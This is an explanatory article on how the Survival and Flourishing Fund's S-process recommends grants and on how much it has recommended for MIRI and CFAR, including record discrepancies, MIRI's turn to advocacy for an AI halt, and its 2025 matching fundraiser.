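# Survival and Flourishing Fund grants to MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality

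## What are SFF, MIRI and CFAR, and how does an SFF grant come about?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes donations to groups that work on the long-term survival of humanity and other sentient life. Most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Since 2019 SFF has repeatedly recommended grants to two linked nonprofits in Berkeley, California: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).

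Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its staff study the danger that an AI more capable than people would pursue goals its makers never intended. For most of MIRI's history they did technical research, much of it mathematical, but more recently they have turned to warning governments and the public.

CFAR began in 2012 as a spin-off from MIRI. It teaches people to reason and decide better, mainly at multi-day residential workshops. It paused these for a time but has since resumed them. Some of the people behind CFAR hoped that clearer thinkers would do better work on risks from AI, and it has run workshops with MIRI for potential AI safety researchers. The two are separate charities and apply to SFF separately.

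### Whose money it is

Tallinn gave to this kind of work before SFF existed. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that mainly helps university researchers who study threats to humanity's survival, ran a grants program with his donations. In 2019 that program provided about $2 million to start SFF, which then took over finding and judging recipients.

SFF keeps a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. This is an account at a public charity. The donor gives up the money permanently and then advises the charity on where to send it. The account appears as "SFF DAF" in SFF's public list of grants, and it funded the entire last round of 2019. From 2020 the list also names individual funders, chiefly Tallinn and, for a few rounds, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, contributed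 to the second round of 2023. Tallinn was the only funder in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and again in 2025. Funding grew from $2.01 million in the last round of 2019 to $21 million in the first round of 2023, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". In its answers to applicants, it says that it publishes recommendations and does not distribute grants. The payment comes from a funder, a donor-advised fund or Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a company whose main client is Tallinn. The figures in SFF's list are therefore recommendations, and a few may never be paid. SFF does not ask grantees for reports afterwards and generally does not track what they do.

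### From application to recommendation

SFF calls its main procedure the S-process, where the S stands for "simulation". A round takes six to eight months.

The application form for an SFF grant also serves as a request for a speculation grant, a quick grant that one trusted person, called a "speculator", can approve ahead of the round. SFF began these grants in 2022 with about 20 volunteers and a combined budget of about $4 million, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025, about 40 speculators had some $20 million between them, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. SFF later deducts the early money from the amount recommended in the round, so if an applicant has already received Y dollars and the round recommends Z, SFF recommends a further max(0, Z − Y). For example, an applicant who has received $50,000 gets $30,000 more if the round recommends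 $80,000. If the round recommends only $20,000, the applicant gets nothing more but keeps the $50,000. Speculators never receive money themselves, but SFF enlarges their budgets when the recommenders in the next round think highly of their choices.

Speculation grants also affect which applications are evaluated, since only applicants who receive one are guaranteed a place in the round. A recommender can add other applications by hand, but rarely does. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. That figure covers only evaluated applications, so it doesn't show how many were left out.

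The applications then go to recommenders, whom SFF and its funders choose anew for each round. In 2025, six of the twelve recommenders served on a main track and three on each of two smaller tracks for work on freedom and fairness in a world with AI. Recommenders must at least skim every eligible application but need not evaluate them all in full.

For each application, a recommender specifies a curve that gives the value of the next dollar at each amount the applicant might already have. In 2021, recommenders entered into the software the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends in between. The curves slope downward because organizations tend to spend their first dollars on their best plans.

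Then the software runs the simulation. The recommenders take turns, and at each turn the software allocates a little money to whichever applicant currently ranks highest on that recommender's curves (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). In 2021, each allocation was $1,000. The recommenders look at the resulting table, vote on which disagreements deserve discussion, debate them, and revise their curves. This continues until the end of the last meeting, when the inputs become final.

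The funder also has curves, but they show how much the funder values deferring to one recommender rather than another. These weights determine how much money each recommender directs. At the end, the funder can still adjust the amounts and can make grants that were never recommended. In 2023, Tallinn gave $1 million to a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round had finished. The round's eventual recommendation for the group was $223,000.

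In 2025 SFF added a simulated participant, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose curves are the average of everyone else's. It accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in that round.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a funder has $100,000 to give, and two recommenders, Ruth and Omar, must divide it between two applicants, Alder and Birch. The funder trusts both recommenders equally, so each directs $50,000, in steps of $10,000. The curves are straight lines to keep the arithmetic easy. If the first dollar is worth *v* and money stops being useful at *L* dollars, then after *x* dollars the next one is worth *v*(1 − *x*/*L*).

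| | Alder: first dollar | Alder: useful up to | Birch: first dollar | Birch: useful up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | $100,000 | 8 | $40,000 |
| Omar | 0 | nothing | 9 | $40,000 |

Ruth goes first and funds Alder. Omar then funds Birch. On her second turn, Ruth values the next dollar at 9 if it goes to Alder and 6 if it goes to Birch, so she picks Alder again, as she does on her other three turns. Omar's first four turns bring Birch to its limit of $40,000. On his fifth, he sees nothing worth funding, so the last $10,000 stays with the funder. Alder ends up with $50,000 and Birch with $40,000.

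Birch would easily have won a vote, since both recommenders rate it highly and Omar thinks Alder is worthless. Yet Alder gets the larger grant, all of it from Ruth. Ruth gave Birch nothing, although she valued its first dollar at 8, because Omar was already funding it. A zero from one recommender may therefore mean either that they think the organization is worthless or that someone else is already funding it, and the final table doesn't show which.

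The amounts can also change when opinions of the applicants stay the same. If the funder trusted Omar three times as much as Ruth, Ruth would direct only $25,000 and Alder's grant would halve. If Birch had credible plans for $80,000 instead of $40,000, Omar would spend his whole share on it, and it would receive $50,000. The size of an SFF grant therefore reflects an organization's quality, but also the size of its plans, the money others are giving it and the funder's trust in particular people.

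The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) explains in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) that its system generally favors "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund". In that round, the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio received a $667,000 recommendation even though at least two recommenders publicly disendorsed it. MIRI's recommendation in the same round came almost entirely from the three people on the Freedom Track.

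This process suits a funder who expects a few grants to do most of the good, because a committee that needed consensus would tend to reject strange ideas along with bad ones. Its drawback is that opposition counts for little. At least in the 2021 version, recommenders could not enter a negative value, so the software treated a project they thought harmful the same as one they thought useless. They could try to talk their colleagues out of funding it or, in an extreme case, issue an ultimatum, though the bar for that was very high.

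### Other routes, and who receives the check

Some of Tallinn's money is granted without an application, through an Initiative Committee that SFF has had since 2024. The committee approaches groups it would like to support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page describes discussions between Tallinn, SFF's advisors Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters, who approve or reject each grant. The process uses no curves or simulation, and SFF does not intend the committee to respond to proposals.

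Matching pledges, new in 2025, are made through the S-process, but the funder pays only as the organization raises donations elsewhere, up to a set maximum. SFF marks these sums with ‡ in its list. The organization chooses its deadline and matching rate, from 0.25x to 4x. In SFF's example, an organization with a $100,000 pledge at 2x must raise $50,000 from others to receive the full amount. At 0.25x, it would have to raise $400,000.

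Applicants accept this condition partly because the algorithm boosts those who do, counting the good that the outside donations would do. SFF hopes the pledges will encourage other donors and make grantees less dependent on the S-process. The boost seems fair to the extent that the match draws in new money, but if the same donors would have given anyway, the algorithm credits the pledge with donations it did not cause.

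SFF can recommend money to an individual researcher, or to a nonprofit project without charity status, only if the work has a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and holds money on a project's behalf. MIRI does this for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future course of AI. CFAR did it until 2024 for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. SFF's list of grants has one column for the organization and another for the receiving charity. If CFAR appears in both columns, the grant is direct support, which CFAR may spend as it sees fit. If the organization is Lightcone and the receiving charity is CFAR, the money only passed through CFAR's accounts, so adding up the receiving charity column greatly overstates how much money CFAR had.

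### A second large funder

SFF named Tallinn as the funder when it opened its 2026 round. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the largest donors to AI safety work, had joined him by the time the results came out. The main round's expected total was $63.64 million, compared with an estimate of $14 million to $28 million.

In 2024 and 2025, Survival and Flourishing Fund recommendations covered only Tallinn's money. Many entries in the fund's list now carry two figures, one per funder, and the two can differ widely. The round's recommendations for Lightcone were $671,000 from Tallinn, mostly as a matching pledge, and $3,011,000 from Moskovitz. For Atlas Computing, another AI safety nonprofit, they were $2,049,000 from Tallinn and $727,000 from Moskovitz. Such differences are roughly what one would expect if each funder sets his own weights on the recommenders and makes his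 own adjustments. AI Impacts received support from both men in 2026, while CFAR's small grant came from Tallinn alone.

### Ties between the fund and its grantees

The people who run SFF know the people it funds. Critch established SFF with Tallinn's support and co-developed the S-process. He also co-founded CFAR and BERI and was once a research fellow at MIRI. Ethan Ashkie, the head of SFC, volunteered at CFAR. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, designed the speculation grants with Critch. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, are among the speculators.

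The obvious worry is favoritism, which may be unconscious. Recommenders have little time and a long list of applicants, so applicants they know have an advantage. Tallinn may give his own money to whomever he likes, but favoritism would still affect applicants the recommenders don't know, who apply in good faith, and outside donors who treat an SFF recommendation as an independent judgment.

SFF handles conflicts of interest through recusal. In the second round of 2021, recommenders declared their conflicts when they first looked over the applications, and voted on each conflict at their first meeting. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not otherwise join the discussion or direct money to the applicant. Similarly, when SFF calculates the value of a speculator's speculation grants, it excludes any estimates that speculator made as a recommender.

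Because the system favors applicants with enthusiastic backers, recusal may cost a well-connected organization money by excluding the one person who would have championed it. But it excludes only the person with the declared conflict, not that person's friends, and it does not affect how recommenders are chosen. The Initiative Committee's voters are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check them for conflicts at all.

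Favoritism is hardest to rule out in the 2025 round. MIRI was an applicant, and Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, were two of the six recommenders on the main track. SFF did not say in its announcement whether they recused themselves from decisions about MIRI. The main track supplied only $46,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000, which is consistent with their having done so. CFAR's result is stronger evidence against favoritism, because its recommendation in 2026 was $5,000 even though one of its co-founders was at the center of SFF and a former volunteer headed SFC.

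## How much has SFF recommended for each organization, round by round?

Since 2019, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has recommended $2,544,000 for MIRI and $2,176,000 for CFAR, counting all the direct support in its public list. It has recommended nearly $11 million more for projects that used one of the two as fiscal sponsor.

Amounts in these rows are in thousands of dollars. "SFF DAF" is SFF's donor-advised fund, ‡ marks a matching pledge, and an asterisk marks a grant that MIRI shared with another fiscal sponsor, Ashgro.

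| Round | Funder | MIRI itself | CFAR itself | Projects via MIRI | Projects via CFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q3 | SFF DAF | – | 110 | – | 260 |
| 2019-Q4 | SFF DAF | – | 150 | 70 | – |
| 2020-H1 | SFF DAF | 20 | – | – | 290 |
| 2020-H1 | Tallinn | 280 | – | 40 | 110 |
| 2020-H1 | McCaleb | 40 | – | 20 | 30 |
| 2020-H2 | SFF DAF | – | 212 | – | – |
| 2020-H2 | Tallinn | 543 | 19 | – | – |
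| 2020-H2 | McCaleb | – | 23 | – | – |
| 2021-H1 | Tallinn | – | 1,207 | 221 | 1,055 |
| 2021-H1 | McCaleb | – | – | 82 | – |
| 2021-H2 | Tallinn | – | – | – | 380 |
| 2021-H2 | Casey and Family Foundation | – | – | – | 500 |
| 2022-H1 | Tallinn | – | – | – | – |
| 2022-H2 | Tallinn | – | 450 | 546 | 1,165 |
| 2023-H1 | Tallinn | – | – | – | 1,733 |
| 2023-H2 | Tallinn | – | – | 179 | 459 |
| 2023-H2 | Future of Life Institute | – | – | 162 | – |
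| 2024 | Tallinn | 54 | – | 103* | – |
| 2024, Initiative Committee | Tallinn | – | – | – | 2,120 |
| 2025 | Tallinn | 1,607‡ | – | 593* | – |
| 2026 | Tallinn | – | 5 | 177 | – |
| 2026 | Moskovitz | – | – | 674 | – |
| **Total** | | **2,544** | **2,176** | **2,867** | **8,102** |

### Direct support

Almost all of MIRI's direct support came from Tallinn ($2,484,000). The 2025 round provided 63% of MIRI's total, and its $1,607,000 was the third-largest recommendation of that round, behind those for the AI Futures Project and the AI Policy Institute. In 2024, MIRI received $54,000 out of $19.01 million.

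SFF recommended more in total for MIRI than for CFAR, but MIRI's 2025 money was also conditional on matching donations. Without that money, MIRI's direct total is $937,000, less than half of CFAR's. None of CFAR's money had a matching condition.

CFAR's support came earlier. Its $1,207,000 grant in the first round of 2021 was the largest of that round and makes up more than half of its total. Tallinn supplied $1,681,000 of the total, SFF's donor-advised fund $472,000 and McCaleb $23,000. SFF started with Tallinn's money, so the donor-advised fund's share could also be counted as his. CFAR's total in 2026 was $5,000, and only one recipient's was lower.

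MIRI has no direct grant in any of the six rounds from 2021 to 2023, and none so far in 2026. CFAR has none from 2023 to 2025. SFF doesn't publish who applied, so a gap doesn't necessarily mean a rejection. The organization may not have applied, it may have applied without getting a speculation grant, or the recommenders may have looked at it and given it nothing.

A blank in the early rounds does not rule out a grant. From the last round of 2019 through at least the first of 2021, any one recommender could veto the group's endorsement of a grant. The funder could still make the grant, but SFF would leave it off the list of endorsed recommendations. The gap in 2026 is provisional because SFF announced three themed rounds alongside the main one, and its list may not yet include the latest recommendations.

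### Money for sponsored projects

Of the $8,102,000 for projects that CFAR sponsored, $7,688,000 was for LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure. Grants through the first round of 2021, totaling $1,745,000, were in LessWrong's name, and later ones, totaling $5,943,000, were in Lightcone's. The two largest were $1,733,000 in the first round of 2023 and $1,720,000 from the Initiative Committee in 2024. Lightcone's $513,500 grant in the main 2024 round is not in the table because it went to Lightcone's own charity.

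The other $414,000 was for smaller projects. Jacob Lagerros is listed twice, for $100,000 each time, for prototypes of "flexHEGs", hardware that would govern the use of AI chips. Rationality Meetups received $140,000, and three other projects received $74,000 in total.

Adding up the receiving-charity column gives $10,278,000 for CFAR, 4.7 times what SFF actually recommended for it. The error is worst for 2023 and 2024, when CFAR is listed as the receiving charity for $4,312,000 but has no grants of its own. Checking each grant's stated purpose catches most of the grants meant for other organizations, but not all. SFF lists the purpose of LessWrong's $260,000 in 2019 only as "General Support", as it does for CFAR's own grants.

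For MIRI the same mistake would roughly double the total. AI Impacts accounts for $1,671,000 of the money for projects that MIRI sponsors. The other $1,196,000 is for a research program led by Sam Eisenstat, which has had grants in 2024, 2025 and 2026. MIRI and Ashgro split the 2025 grant of $593,000 equally, and MIRI is the only sponsor for the $500,000 in 2026. For the $103,000 in 2024 SFF names both sponsors but not their shares. MIRI's accounts were therefore due between $796,500 and $899,500 of the Eisenstat money. (The 2024 row also has a ‡ after Ashgro's name. It can't mean a matching pledge, because SFF had none until 2025.)

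Adding these sums to MIRI's direct support gives $5.0 million to $5.1 million. The difference matters most in 2026, when MIRI has no direct grant but is the receiving charity for $851,000, about four-fifths of it from Moskovitz. That money shows how much he and Tallinn were willing to give for AI Impacts and Eisenstat's research, not whether either of them wanted to fund MIRI's own plans.

### Where the records disagree

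SFF's list appears incomplete for the last round of 2019. It attributes the whole round to the donor-advised fund, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists 15 more grants, all from Tallinn and totaling $1,090,000, including $50,000 for CFAR and $30,000 for AI Impacts. These grants and the donor-advised fund's $920,000 add up to exactly the $2.01 million that SFF gives elsewhere as the round's total. It therefore seems more likely that the list omits the grants than that they were canceled, although SFF may have taken its total from the announcement. Including them raises CFAR's direct total to $2,226,000 and AI Impacts' total to $1,701,000.

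The two rounds that matter most for the early totals don't have this problem. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) and *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) give the same amounts for MIRI, CFAR and their projects as the list does.

Not every recommendation is paid, and the listed amount may include money already awarded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $54,000 for MIRI in 2024, but it had already awarded $40,000 of that as a speculation grant, so the round added only $14,000.

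SFF is also inconsistent about which figure it lists when a speculation grant exceeds the final recommendation. For 2024, it lists the $480,000 speculation grant to a laboratory at the Australian National University rather than the $32,000 recommendation. For 2025, it lists the $383,000 recommendation for the Secure AI Project rather than the $520,000 speculation grant. This doesn't affect the 2024 and 2025 figures for MIRI or the Eisenstat program, whose speculation grants were smaller than their recommendations.

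In its list, SFF marks MIRI's full 2025 grant of $1,607,000 as a matching pledge, but in its announcement it splits the sum into a pledge of $1,392,000 and a speculation grant of $215,000. Both can be right, because SFF also reports that $0.88 million of that round's speculation grants were conditional on matching, and MIRI's was probably among them. Lightcone's entries fit the same pattern, with a pledge of $500,000 and a speculation grant of $150,000 in the announcement and a single pledge of $650,000 in the list.

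The two rows for Lagerros list the same funder, amount, receiving charity and purpose, so one may be a duplicate. Both also appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's separate list of Initiative Committee grants, but SFF may have copied one list from the other. They could also be two real grants, since seven other rows separate them and the committee funded several other recipients more than once that year. If one row is a mistake, the total for projects sponsored by CFAR falls to $8,002,000, but CFAR's direct total doesn't change.

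The largest discrepancy is in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated on April 30, 2026, which credits SFF with $3,372,000. That is $828,000 more than the direct grants to MIRI in SFF's list. The high figure is also odd because Tallinn, who supplied nearly all of the direct money, has a separate entry of $1,631,447.

An outside count from 2022 fits SFF's list much better. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on MIRI, as edited by Leo (2022), put SFF's support at nearly $900,000 as of June 2022. On SFF's list, the two rounds of 2020 total $883,000.

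Sponsored projects explain at least part of the excess. In the November 2021 version of MIRI's *Top Contributors*, Tallinn's total was $546,000 lower and the Future of Life Institute's was $162,000 lower. The two donors gave exactly those amounts to AI Impacts in 2022 and 2023. MIRI therefore seems to count money for AI Impacts as contributions to itself.

MIRI's figure for SFF may cover all the money from Tallinn and SFF's donor-advised fund that was due to pass through MIRI before 2026, except the $546,000 already under Tallinn's name. That would be $2,504,000 in direct support, $540,000 for AI Impacts and, if MIRI took half of each shared grant, $348,000 for Eisenstat. The total is $3,392,000, only $20,000 more than MIRI's figure. But MIRI's 2021 version had no entry for SFF, and Tallinn's total did not fall when MIRI added one. If this explanation is right, either the 2021 version left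 out the older grants or MIRI now counts them twice.

Another calculation comes even closer, within $1,000. MIRI says its totals include "matching funds leveraged", which might mean it credits SFF with the outside donations that the 2025 pledge matched dollar for dollar. Counting that grant twice and adding the 2024 grants for MIRI and Eisenstat gives $3,371,000. This would also explain why SFF was absent in 2021, but it leaves out the 2025 grant for Eisenstat and Tallinn's 2023 grant for AI Impacts, for no obvious reason.

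The discrepancy remains unexplained. Neither MIRI nor SFF has confirmed either calculation, and with so many grants to combine, a total can easily come close to the right number by accident. The $2,544,000 is the safer figure for SFF's recommended support of MIRI itself, because the round and funder are known for each part of it.

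## How much did MIRI depend on SFF, and did its change of strategy alter the case for funding it?

MIRI could have done without SFF for most of the fund's existence. In 2020, MIRI's most expensive year, SFF recommended $883,000, about 11% of the $7.7 million MIRI spent. SFF then recommended nothing for MIRI itself for three years. In 2024 it recommended $54,000, about 1% of the $5.6 million that MIRI expected to spend. The share became large only in 2025, when SFF recommended $1,607,000, about 23% of the $7.1 million spending figure for that year in MIRI's appeal to donors (MIRI, 2025).

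Even the 23% partly reflects timing. MIRI could collect the 2025 grant only by matching it with donations, most of which arrived in the last week of December, so the money was effectively for 2026. It was 20% of the $8 million MIRI expected to spend in 2026. MIRI's published figures imply that it spent between $42 million and $49 million from 2019 to 2025, and SFF's $2,544,000 was only 5% or 6% of that.

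### The donors who mattered more

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, is the largest donor on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of contributors, at $15.9 million. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has given $5.4 million. Tallinn has given $1.6 million under his own name, and BERI has given $1.1 million. Some of BERI's money was probably Tallinn's, since his donations funded its grants program. Even with all of BERI's money and the full $3.4 million that MIRI lists for SFF, Tallinn's total would be about $6.1 million, or 38% of Open Philanthropy's.

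The list omits MIRI's biggest donor of the time, presumably because it names only people who want recognition. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15.6 million. MIRI could spend up to $2.5 million of this a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. Buterin gave $4.4 million at almost the same time. With Open Philanthropy's $7.7 million grant in 2020, these gifts came to $27.7 million, or roughly four years of spending. MIRI ran no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, which it credits to the support it received in 2020 and 2021.

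These gifts may also explain much of the gap in SFF's support. The S-process allocates money by what the next dollar would achieve, which is little for an organization with years of money in the bank. At the end of 2024 MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserve and told readers it had no urgent need of funds. SFF recommended $54,000 that year. By the end of 2025 MIRI expected its reserves to be down to $10 million, and SFF recommended thirty times as much as it had in 2024.

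### From research to warning

Donors who gave to MIRI in 2020 and 2021 were funding a research organization. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) describes a 2019 award of $2.65 million to MIRI, with plans for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), workshops for computer scientists, internships and a summer fellows program.

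At the end of 2020 MIRI admitted its main line of research had stalled. It began to cut back, and in 2023 it turned to communications and policy. When MIRI described the new strategy to donors in 2024, it said alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now thought extinction extremely likely unless governments suspended work on the most advanced AI.

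About $10.6 million of the anonymous investor's $15.6 million became available in 2023 or later. The gift, made while MIRI was still focused on research, therefore helped pay for its new strategy, and MIRI did not immediately have to find out whether anyone else would fund it.

The main product of that strategy so far is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if a company built it with anything like current methods. The book reached seventh on the New York Times nonfiction list but has cost MIRI far more than it has earned. MIRI also has a governance team, which has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence and studies how governments could verify each other's compliance.

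MIRI's 2026 budget projection had $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. The research figure includes most of MIRI's governance work, so it overstates the budget for alignment research, which MIRI still supports on a small scale.

### The case for the new MIRI

MIRI argues that if superintelligence would be lethal and research will not make it safe in time, people have to stop building it, and that before that can happen, governments must understand the danger. MIRI thinks that few scientists explain the danger candidly and that its own staff have a record of getting such ideas heard. As evidence, it cites the book, the millions of views of interviews with the book's authors, and members of the US Congress who said the book had influenced their thinking.

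The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has written more about these decisions than any other SFF recommender. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) put MIRI in his highest confidence category and called the book "at least a modest success on its own terms". He thinks people should fund MIRI to do whatever it judges best, "even when I disagree with their approach", but only if they share its view of the world. His endorsement therefore gives a reason to choose MIRI only to donors who already believe in a halt.

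In 2025, Mowshowitz sat on the Freedom Track, which supplied nearly all of MIRI's grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't publish individual recommendations, so his share of that grant is unknown. He and Nell Watson, the only other named member, had also been on the track in 2024, when MIRI received little. A change of recommenders therefore doesn't look like the main reason for the increase, although the third member is anonymous and may have been new.

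Personal loyalty doesn't explain it well either. MIRI's contributor list includes $25,010 from Mowshowitz and $45,500 from Scott Siskind, who writes as Scott Alexander. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced both as recommenders for 2024, so at least two of MIRI's past donors were recommenders in the round that gave it $54,000. Ethan Ashkie, now the head of SFC, and Eric Rogstad, an SFF advisor, are also on the list, with more than $120,000 each. Competition had also increased. In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Mowshowitz (2024) recalled seeing few good opportunities as a recommender in 2021 and "an embarrassment of riches" in 2024, with more than twice as many applications.

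Tallinn wants something close to what MIRI wants. International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) reports that in a BBC interview in December 2026 he called for a moratorium on developing the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. Companies would stop training, but people could keep using existing models, according to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026). The moratorium would bind Anthropic, whose first large funding round Tallinn led in 2021.

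The interview doesn't establish that Tallinn funds MIRI because it agrees with him. It came a year after the 2025 grant, and Mowshowitz says that Tallinn set up SFF largely to avoid making such decisions himself. Still, *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Mowshowitz, 2024) explains that recommenders are supposed to judge applicants by Tallinn's charitable goals. A recommender who knows that Tallinn wants a halt therefore has some reason to value MIRI more.

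### The case against it

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum have complained for years that MIRI gives donors little to judge it by. One wrote in 2024 that its annual update barely described what it had done that year. MIRI agreed that the update was light on details, said it had spent much of the year hiring and setting up teams, and called it reasonable for donors to wait. During the 2025 fundraiser, another critic asked for a list of projects, including failures, with their costs. A MIRI employee replied, in a personal capacity, that the book and the earlier mathematical work on agents had been clear successes, while an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee added that MIRI wants donors who will back a series of experiments, most of which fail, and that people who want measurable results should give it less.

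That answer is frank, but it leaves donors with little to judge by except their opinion of the people in charge. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk, questions those people's judgment about AI because she thinks they fail to update their beliefs. Yudkowsky once had little faith in deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, in which a neural network learns from large amounts of data. Collier notes that he was wrong about this, and that his conclusion has stayed the same even though the technology has changed completely. She adds that current systems learn from human writing, which might make them more humanlike than the ones he first had in mind.

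Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered that the argument never depended on how anyone would build the AI. He compared it to playing chess against a far stronger program, where the winner is easy to predict even though the moves aren't. In his view deep learning makes things worse, because developers don't understand the systems they train. A critic replied that Sabien was defending an easier claim than the one in the book. The critic said that any superintelligence might be hard to make safe, but that showing it would almost certainly kill everyone requires knowing a good deal about how it works.

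I think the critic has a point about the logic, but it weakens the book's title more than the case for funding MIRI, because someone who put the chance of extinction at 20% might still want a halt. MIRI, however, campaigns on near-certainty. If that is a mistake, donors are paying to spread an overstatement, and policymakers who notice may discount the rest of what MIRI says.

Another critic, who had brought up Collier's review, accused Yudkowsky and others at MIRI of reacting to disagreement with anger and contempt, and argued that this is even more harmful for advocates than for researchers. However, the book's endorsers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon and included former national security officials, which is some evidence that MIRI can reach people beyond its admirers. Still, MIRI described journalists' reactions as often polarized and said it was too early to assess the book's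 impact with confidence. It also wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments and formats work, and an advocacy group should ideally fill that job before it grows.

Another objection is that a global halt may never be achievable. One donor who wants a ban, and who thought MIRI's book launch had gone better than expected, still called it a bad plan, only less bad than the others. That donor liked MIRI's policy research but preferred to give to PauseAI US, which organizes protests and letters to Congress. A donor can therefore agree with MIRI about the danger and still think the money is better spent elsewhere.

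The 2025 round contains a faint sign of divided opinion. The main track gave $46,000 to MIRI and $251,000 to Eisenstat's research program, which MIRI co-sponsors. Most of that track's recommenders may have preferred the research. They could equally have seen that the Freedom Track was funding MIRI and left it to that track. If Bourgon and Soares recused themselves, there were also fewer people to argue for MIRI.

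The last objection is that MIRI was asking for more money while it still had reserves. In late 2025 it had $10 million, enough for 15 months at its expected rate of spending. MIRI replies that two years of reserves let it hire people and start long projects without constantly raising money. Mowshowitz argues more generally that if donors give only to organizations about to run out of money, they reward groups for putting their best work in danger and punish the careful ones. That seems a good reason not to penalize reserves, but it doesn't show that a third or fourth year of them would do much good.

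MIRI's change of strategy therefore altered the case for funding it. In 2019, the case depended on whether a small group of researchers could make progress on a very hard technical problem, while in 2025 it depended on whether a halt was desirable and whether MIRI could help bring one about. A donor could consistently accept either case and reject the other.

### The December 2025 fundraiser

MIRI had wondered since 2024 whether its old supporters would pay for its new work. It tested this in December 2025 with a fundraiser that had a target of $6 million and a stretch target of $10 million. Of the $6 million, $4.4 million was to come from donors and $1.6 million from SFF, which would match donations dollar for dollar. MIRI told donors that all of the SFF money depended on their matching it, so the part first awarded as a speculation grant was probably conditional too.

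MIRI's 2025 fundraiser started badly. Partway through December, a LessWrong reader noticed that donors had given only about $273,000 and calculated that, at that pace, MIRI would lose more than $1.2 million of the match. Donations had reached $514,853 by Christmas Eve. Donors then gave $1,287,584 in a week, including $582,427 on December 31, which brought the total to $1,802,437, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The SFF money raised that to $3.4 million, about 57% of the target.

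Of the roughly 350 donors, 195 were new, but the 155 returning ones gave 62% of the money. MIRI had raised only 41% of what it wanted from donors. It suggested that a weak cryptocurrency market had hurt its fundraising, since crypto donors had given generously in better years.

### Did a $1,000 donation move SFF's money?

Matching offers often add less than donors are led to expect, because the matching money would have gone to the charity anyway. On LessWrong, someone who worked part-time for SFF said that this match was "pretty counterfactual", because whatever MIRI failed to claim would go back to Tallinn. Another commenter pointed out that if MIRI was going to reach $1.6 million regardless, one more donation would not bring in any extra money from SFF.

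SFF matches what donors give, up to its pledge of $1,607,000. An extra $1,000 therefore brings another $1,000 from SFF while donations are below the pledge, and nothing once they have passed it. Donors ended up giving $195,437 more than the pledge, so SFF would still have paid in full without any single $1,000 gift. Only a gift of more than $195,437 would have increased SFF's payment, and a gift of $250,000 would have increased it by only $54,563.

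But donors had to decide without hindsight. On Christmas Eve, when MIRI was almost $1.1 million short, someone giving $1,000 might reasonably have put the chance of missing the pledge at 60%. The gift could then be expected to move about $600. According to the final accounts, donations were still about $387,000 short on the morning of December 31.

The margin also looked much smaller at first. In January 2026 MIRI counted "just over 1.6M" in donations, so it may have been within a few thousand dollars of the pledge. MIRI later added mailed checks, employers' matching gifts and payments from donor-advised funds. If SFF had paid on the January count, a $1,000 gift could well have mattered. A total so close to the pledge suggests that many late donors were trying to secure the match, as MIRI believes, although charities receive a lot of money at the end of every year.

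Donors could claim less credit for two further reasons. The part-time SFF worker guessed that, without a matching condition, SFF would have given MIRI less, "but not a lot less". If so, the donors mostly secured money that MIRI would have received anyway had there been no condition. And moving money from Tallinn to MIRI is a gain only if MIRI would use it better than Tallinn's next choice. SFF's budget is flexible, so unclaimed money would not automatically have gone to another applicant, but Tallinn might well have given it away later.

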